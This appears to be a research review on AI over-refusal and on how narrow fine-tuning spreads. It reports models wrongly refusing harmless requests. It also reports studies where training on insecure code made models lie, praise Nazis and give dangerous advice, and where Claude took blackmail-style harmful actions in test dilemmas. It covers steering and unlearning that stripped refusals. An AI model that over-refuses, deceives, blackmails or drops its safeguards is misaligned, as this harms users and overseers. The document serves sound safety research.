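A request about hugging shows what such an error could look like. The small model Gemma-2-2b answered the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person" without objection. Researchers then calculated which features in an early layer would raise the refusal score most if strengthened. A feature for sexual content ranked highest, while features for social gestures and farewells worked against refusal. When the researchers strengthened the sexual-content feature, the model refused and treated the hug as sexual.

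In a refusal of this kind, the model misclassifies a harmless request as belonging to a category it has learned to refuse, then applies the prohibition as usual. Similarity to sexual requests could predict this error better than similarity to the average of all harmful requests, which might miss it in the same way that a prototype model misses a harmless case close to an unusual forbidden one. The researchers chose the prompt by hand because it was close to the border of refusal, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are.

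### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can also refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared representations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that a chat program adds after the instruction. Tokens are the words, word fragments and markers that a model processes one by one.

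The model's internal representations of harmless requests that it refused tended to lie closer to those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction. At the end of the prompt, they lay closer to those of harmful requests that it refused. Harmful requests that it answered showed the reverse pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first position mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of harm than the refusal direction did, which fits the results on category-specific signals.

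They tested the distinction by asking the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of harm. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because "No" is also a word used to refuse. If the refusal direction makes such words more likely, it would favour "No" whatever the model's assessment.

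The two positions may explain an apparent conflict with *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. That study trained simple classifiers to separate malicious from benign prompts in three models, then tested the classifiers on 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The classifiers mostly grouped these with the malicious prompts, and the OR-Bench prompts had higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than ordinary requests did. The study took its representations from the last token of the input. If that token follows the chat markers, its representation may already reflect the coming refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that features linked to refusal are most active on the closing markers.

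A request's similarity to harmful requests therefore means different things depending on where it is measured. High similarity at the end of the instruction suggests that the model has misclassified the request as harmful. High similarity only at the end of the prompt may result from the decision to refuse. A forecast based on similarity at the end of the instruction should catch errors like the one about hugging, but would miss refusals of requests that the model represents as harmless.

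### The choice of layer and measure

The similarity between two categories of prompt depends on the layer where it is measured. *COSMIC* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts varied greatly between layers and was unusually high in Gemma-2-27B. Early layers may mostly reflect wording. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a simple classifier could tell three forms of the same prompts apart almost perfectly even in the first layer, but a strong link with refusal appeared only in later layers. A layer that separates two sets of prompts well may therefore not matter for refusal.

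Researchers also have to decide whether to subtract the component that all representations share. Suppose the target is at (10, 2, 0) and two harmless requests are at (10, 0, 2) and (10, −2, 0). Their cosine similarities to the target are 0.96 and 0.92, so both look close to it. If the average of all requests is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it changes the similarities to 0 (unrelated) and −1 (opposite).

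Comparing whole representations can also miss that two requests lead to the same outcome. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared questions that models refused because they lacked the knowledge with questions they refused for safety reasons. At every layer, the representations of these two groups were less similar to each other than those of the matched control questions were.

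The similarity between two directions depends on the data. Maskey and colleagues measured 0.41 for Llama on their five original tasks at layer 17, but their comparison on the extended set of tasks gave 0.67. If kernel similarity covers all the weights, researchers don't need to choose a layer, but they still have to decide which part of the reply to measure.

These choices make it easy to find a good fit after the fact. With 32 layers, four candidate tokens and three measures, there are 384 ways to calculate similarity in a model. Even if none had a real connection with refusal, about 19 would pass a statistical test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. Reporting the best one would look like strong evidence for the similarity hypothesis. The same caution applies to *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety Decision Boundary* (2025), which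 places the prompts most prone to over-refusal near the harmful region, and to the distances that Xue and colleagues measured from harmless rewrites of training requests.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, came close to fixing these choices in advance and testing them on a new subject. They studied posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such posts call for support, even though their subject resembles that of some forbidden requests. They calculated a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. They read each post's score at the model's middle layer, a choice that didn't depend on which posts the model refused.

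When one refused and one answered post were picked at random, the refused post had the higher score 73% to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini, depending on the data set, and 88% to 93% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Chance would give 50%. The direction therefore tended to distinguish refused posts from answered ones even on a subject that was not used to calculate it.

This is good evidence that refusals on different subjects share a signal, but it does not yet show that side effects can be predicted in advance. Goel and colleagues took the scores from models already trained to refuse, at the last token of the prompt, where the coming refusal may already be detectable. The calculation needs only harmful and harmless instructions, so a researcher could repeat it on a model before refusal training and at the end of the user's text. If those earlier scores still predicted which posts the trained model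 refused, the signal couldn't be a trace of the refusals themselves.

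## Narrow training with broad effects

The similarity scores discussed so far compare one request with another, so they could miss side effects that come from a character the model has inferred from its training, like the anxious official imagined at the start. Such a character could have broader effects than the rules some people followed in the colour experiments, because it isn't tied to any topic.

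### The argument in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The constitution argues that teaching Claude one narrow habit will often change how it sees its own character in general. Suppose Claude learned to obey the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", including on the rare occasions when a referral doesn't serve the person. It might then come to see itself as something that puts its own protection ahead of the person's needs.

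The rule in effect forbids discussing feelings without a referral. The similarity hypothesis predicts needless referrals on related subjects, such as when a user asks about a sad film. The constitution's argument predicts self-protective answers to questions where a mistake could bring blame, such as those about tax or ladders, but few such answers to questions about the film.

Askell and colleagues use this example to argue for explained judgement over unexplained rules, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Most of the evidence that narrow training can have such broad effects comes from experiments that train models to behave badly.

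### Insecure code and odd tastes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained chat models to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One trained the model on the same requests paired with secure code. The other kept exactly the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

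*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out of the tests. The model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also worked.

The prompt's meaning must have mattered, because a placebo prompt with nearly the same wording, which didn't mention the errors, gave no protection. Adding any prompt during training makes later questions without it less similar to the training examples, but this difference alone did not limit the spread.

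Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the equation for a single training step, this would shrink the gap G between the model's prediction and the desired output. A smaller gap should also weaken the coding habit, but the habit survived. This seems to favour the explanation that the model infers a character from its training data. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became broadly misaligned, while stopping at step 8 preserved the coding skill without the misalignment. Weaker training could therefore preserve the habit and prevent the misalignment without any inference about character.

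The hardest result to explain by similarity between topics comes from a data set in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues found that training on these harmless answers also caused misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in GPT-4.1 with four tests, including one of whether the model would frame a colleague. The average misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49.

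### Characters inside the model

Measurements inside models suggest that these very different behaviours share features associated with immoral characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that pushes a model towards misalignment when strengthened. The texts that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal the same way. They traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

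Refusal also depends on such directions. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), pushing Llama towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona direction in late layers restored refusal, but removing a random direction didn't. A change of persona could therefore alter refusals on many subjects, although this experiment doesn't show that refusal training causes such a change.

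Tagade and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment involves a coherent bad character. They asked each trained model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave varied answers that often failed to name the model or its developer. The models' ability to recognise their own writing generally fell to about chance. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training destabilises the model's good character. This makes side effects harder to forecast, because one can predict what a model would refuse only if it has a stable character, such as that of a cautious official.

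### Similarity still affects where misalignment appears

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can depend on how closely a test resembles the training. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a coding format.

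Stating an educational purpose in the training examples also did not remove the effect entirely. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing class materials and a legitimate purpose. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the effects of topic similarity and task similarity separately. They made training sets from three topics, such as medicine and finance, and four tasks, such as advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. In an artificial language where the researchers could set both similarities, misalignment spread more as either increased, and task similarity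 again had the larger effect. Predictions based on topic similarity alone would therefore miss much of the pattern.

Some traits hardly depend on topic at all. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to flatter users who asked for legal or medical advice. Flattery then became about as common on the other topics they tested. Unsafe advice spread less evenly, but its rate in one topic predicted its rate in another through the formula

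Φ⁻¹(rate in new topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in trained topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.63 for β, a rate of 50% in the trained topic predicts 31% in the new one, and 84% predicts 55%.

The researchers had to fit α and β for each pair of topics, so their formula uses damage measured in some models to predict damage in another, and doesn't predict it from similarity. When they predicted unsafe advice in a model left out of the fit, the formula typically explained about two-thirds of the variation. The slope, β, also depended on which layers they trained. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. The topics were the same both times, so their similarity before training can't explain the difference.

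### Removing refusal from one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, ran the reverse of refusal training. They collected a model's refusals in one domain, trained the model to make those refusals less likely, and tested it in seven domains. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell.

| Domain tested | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | Mistral, safety refusals removed | Qwen, safety refusals removed |
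|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 61 | 83 | 57 | 80 |
| Safety | 30 | 7 | 57 | 80 |
| Bias | 2 | 6 | 57 | 38 |
| Toxicity | 1 | 0 | 4 | 29 |
| Sensitive content | rose by 1 | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| Medical and legal | 6 | 0 | 29 | 8 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |

Removing refusals about cybersecurity mostly affected safety in Mistral, while removing refusals about safety had wide effects in both models. In Qwen, removing safety refusals also cut refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 51.5% to 10.5%. "Safety" was a broad target, made up of prompts from several general benchmarks, so some of the spread may come from overlap between the domains.

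Before the training, the researchers compared representations at layer 5, a layer taken from earlier work on refusal. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was more similar to the safety prompts than to the others, and the safety direction overlapped with every domain. This broadly matches the losses, but with two targets and no reported correlation, it is weak evidence that similarity can predict the damage. The researchers report these similarities only for Mistral, and in Qwen, removing cybersecurity refusals affected sensitive content more than safety.

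A generally more compliant character doesn't easily explain the results either, because Mistral still refused 96.5% of the toxicity prompts after losing most of its refusals about safety, bias and cybersecurity. However, its refusal scores for toxicity may have started so far above the threshold that a general drop had little visible effect.

Comparing the results with the original model may also overstate the damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that training Llama only on correct advice reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A fairer baseline would be a model with the same amount of harmless training.

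### Training a prohibition instead of a vice

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safe replies to requests about either harassment or illegal acts. Even the least successful copy gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often. The copies also became safer in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the narrow training data. For example, the copies trained on safe replies about illegal acts gave fewer unsafe answers to requests for misinformation.

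Training a model to avoid a behaviour can therefore affect its other behaviour as broadly as training it to behave badly. To test whether the models had learned more than to be good in general, the researchers wrote the safe replies according to four sets of principles, based on consequences, duty, virtue or obedience to humans. They then asked each model whether it agreed with 360 ethical statements.

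Models trained on replies based on consequences became more utilitarian and gave less weight to fixed duties, while models trained on replies based on duty shifted in the opposite direction. The training requests were the same, so similarity between requests can't explain the difference. The results for virtue and obedience were less clear, partly because the original model's answers already agreed with virtue ethics.

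These tests used harmful requests and ethical opinions, so they show desirable generalisation and a change in stated values, not collateral damage. The refusals of maths problems described earlier are closer to the damage the constitution warns about, but something other than character might explain them.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) hints that training restraint can have unwanted effects on other traits. Training four models to avoid risk also made all four more likely to prefer short-term rewards.

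Stating the reasons for a prohibition can matter more than choosing examples close to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act badly in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the replies included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

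In a third data set, users faced an ethical dilemma and Claude advised them. This data was less similar to the test, but training on it matched the best result from the similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The result is evidence against predicting the effects of training from how similar the situations are. It also supports the constitution's preference for explained behaviour, but it doesn't show that an unexplained rule gives a model a worse view of itself.

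### When shared character counts as similarity

A defender of the similarity hypothesis can reply that a shared character is a form of similarity. If a network represents writing insecure code and planning to frame a colleague as acts of the same malicious person, the two are close in its representations despite their different topics. On this view, the results above are evidence only against similarity measures based on topic or wording.

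The reply is plausible, but it could explain any result after the fact. If a model wrongly refuses questions about both tax and ladders, a researcher can always describe a character that would refuse both. To predict the result, the researcher has to measure how similar the characters are before training.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) forecast how training a model on one value would affect others, using 66 values drawn from Claude's constitution. They trained separate copies of four models on 49 of these values, one per value, and measured how far each copy moved towards or away from all 66. They based the forecast on the average difference in a model's internal activity between replies that supported a value and replies that opposed it, which they calculated without using the copies trained on individual values.

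The cosine similarity between two values' representations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how much training on one changed the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of only 0.05. The effects were partly asymmetric, so no symmetric measure could have done better than about 0.89. This gives the reply some support from a forecast made in advance, but most of the variation remains unexplained and the experiment didn't measure losses on harmless requests.

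A test on a prohibition could use the constitution's example. Before training, the experimenter would find the direction that separates self-protective replies from frank ones, then use it to predict which harmless questions the training will affect. One set of questions would be emotional but carry no risk of blame, and a second set would carry that risk without being emotional. Both sets would start with the same rate of self-protective answers.

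The experimenter would then train three copies of the model on the same referrals: one with no explanation, one with a prompt saying that the service is legally required to refer people, and one with a similarly worded placebo prompt. The experimenter would ask the test questions both with and without wording from the training data, since misalignment sometimes appears only when a prompt resembles that data.

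The character account predicts more self-protective answers on the questions with a risk of blame, and a smaller effect in the copy that had the legal explanation. It would fail if the damage fell mainly on the emotional questions and the explanation made no difference. If the damage followed the risk of blame but the direction measured beforehand didn't predict which answers would get worse, the character account could still be right, but the claim that character is a form of similarity would fail.
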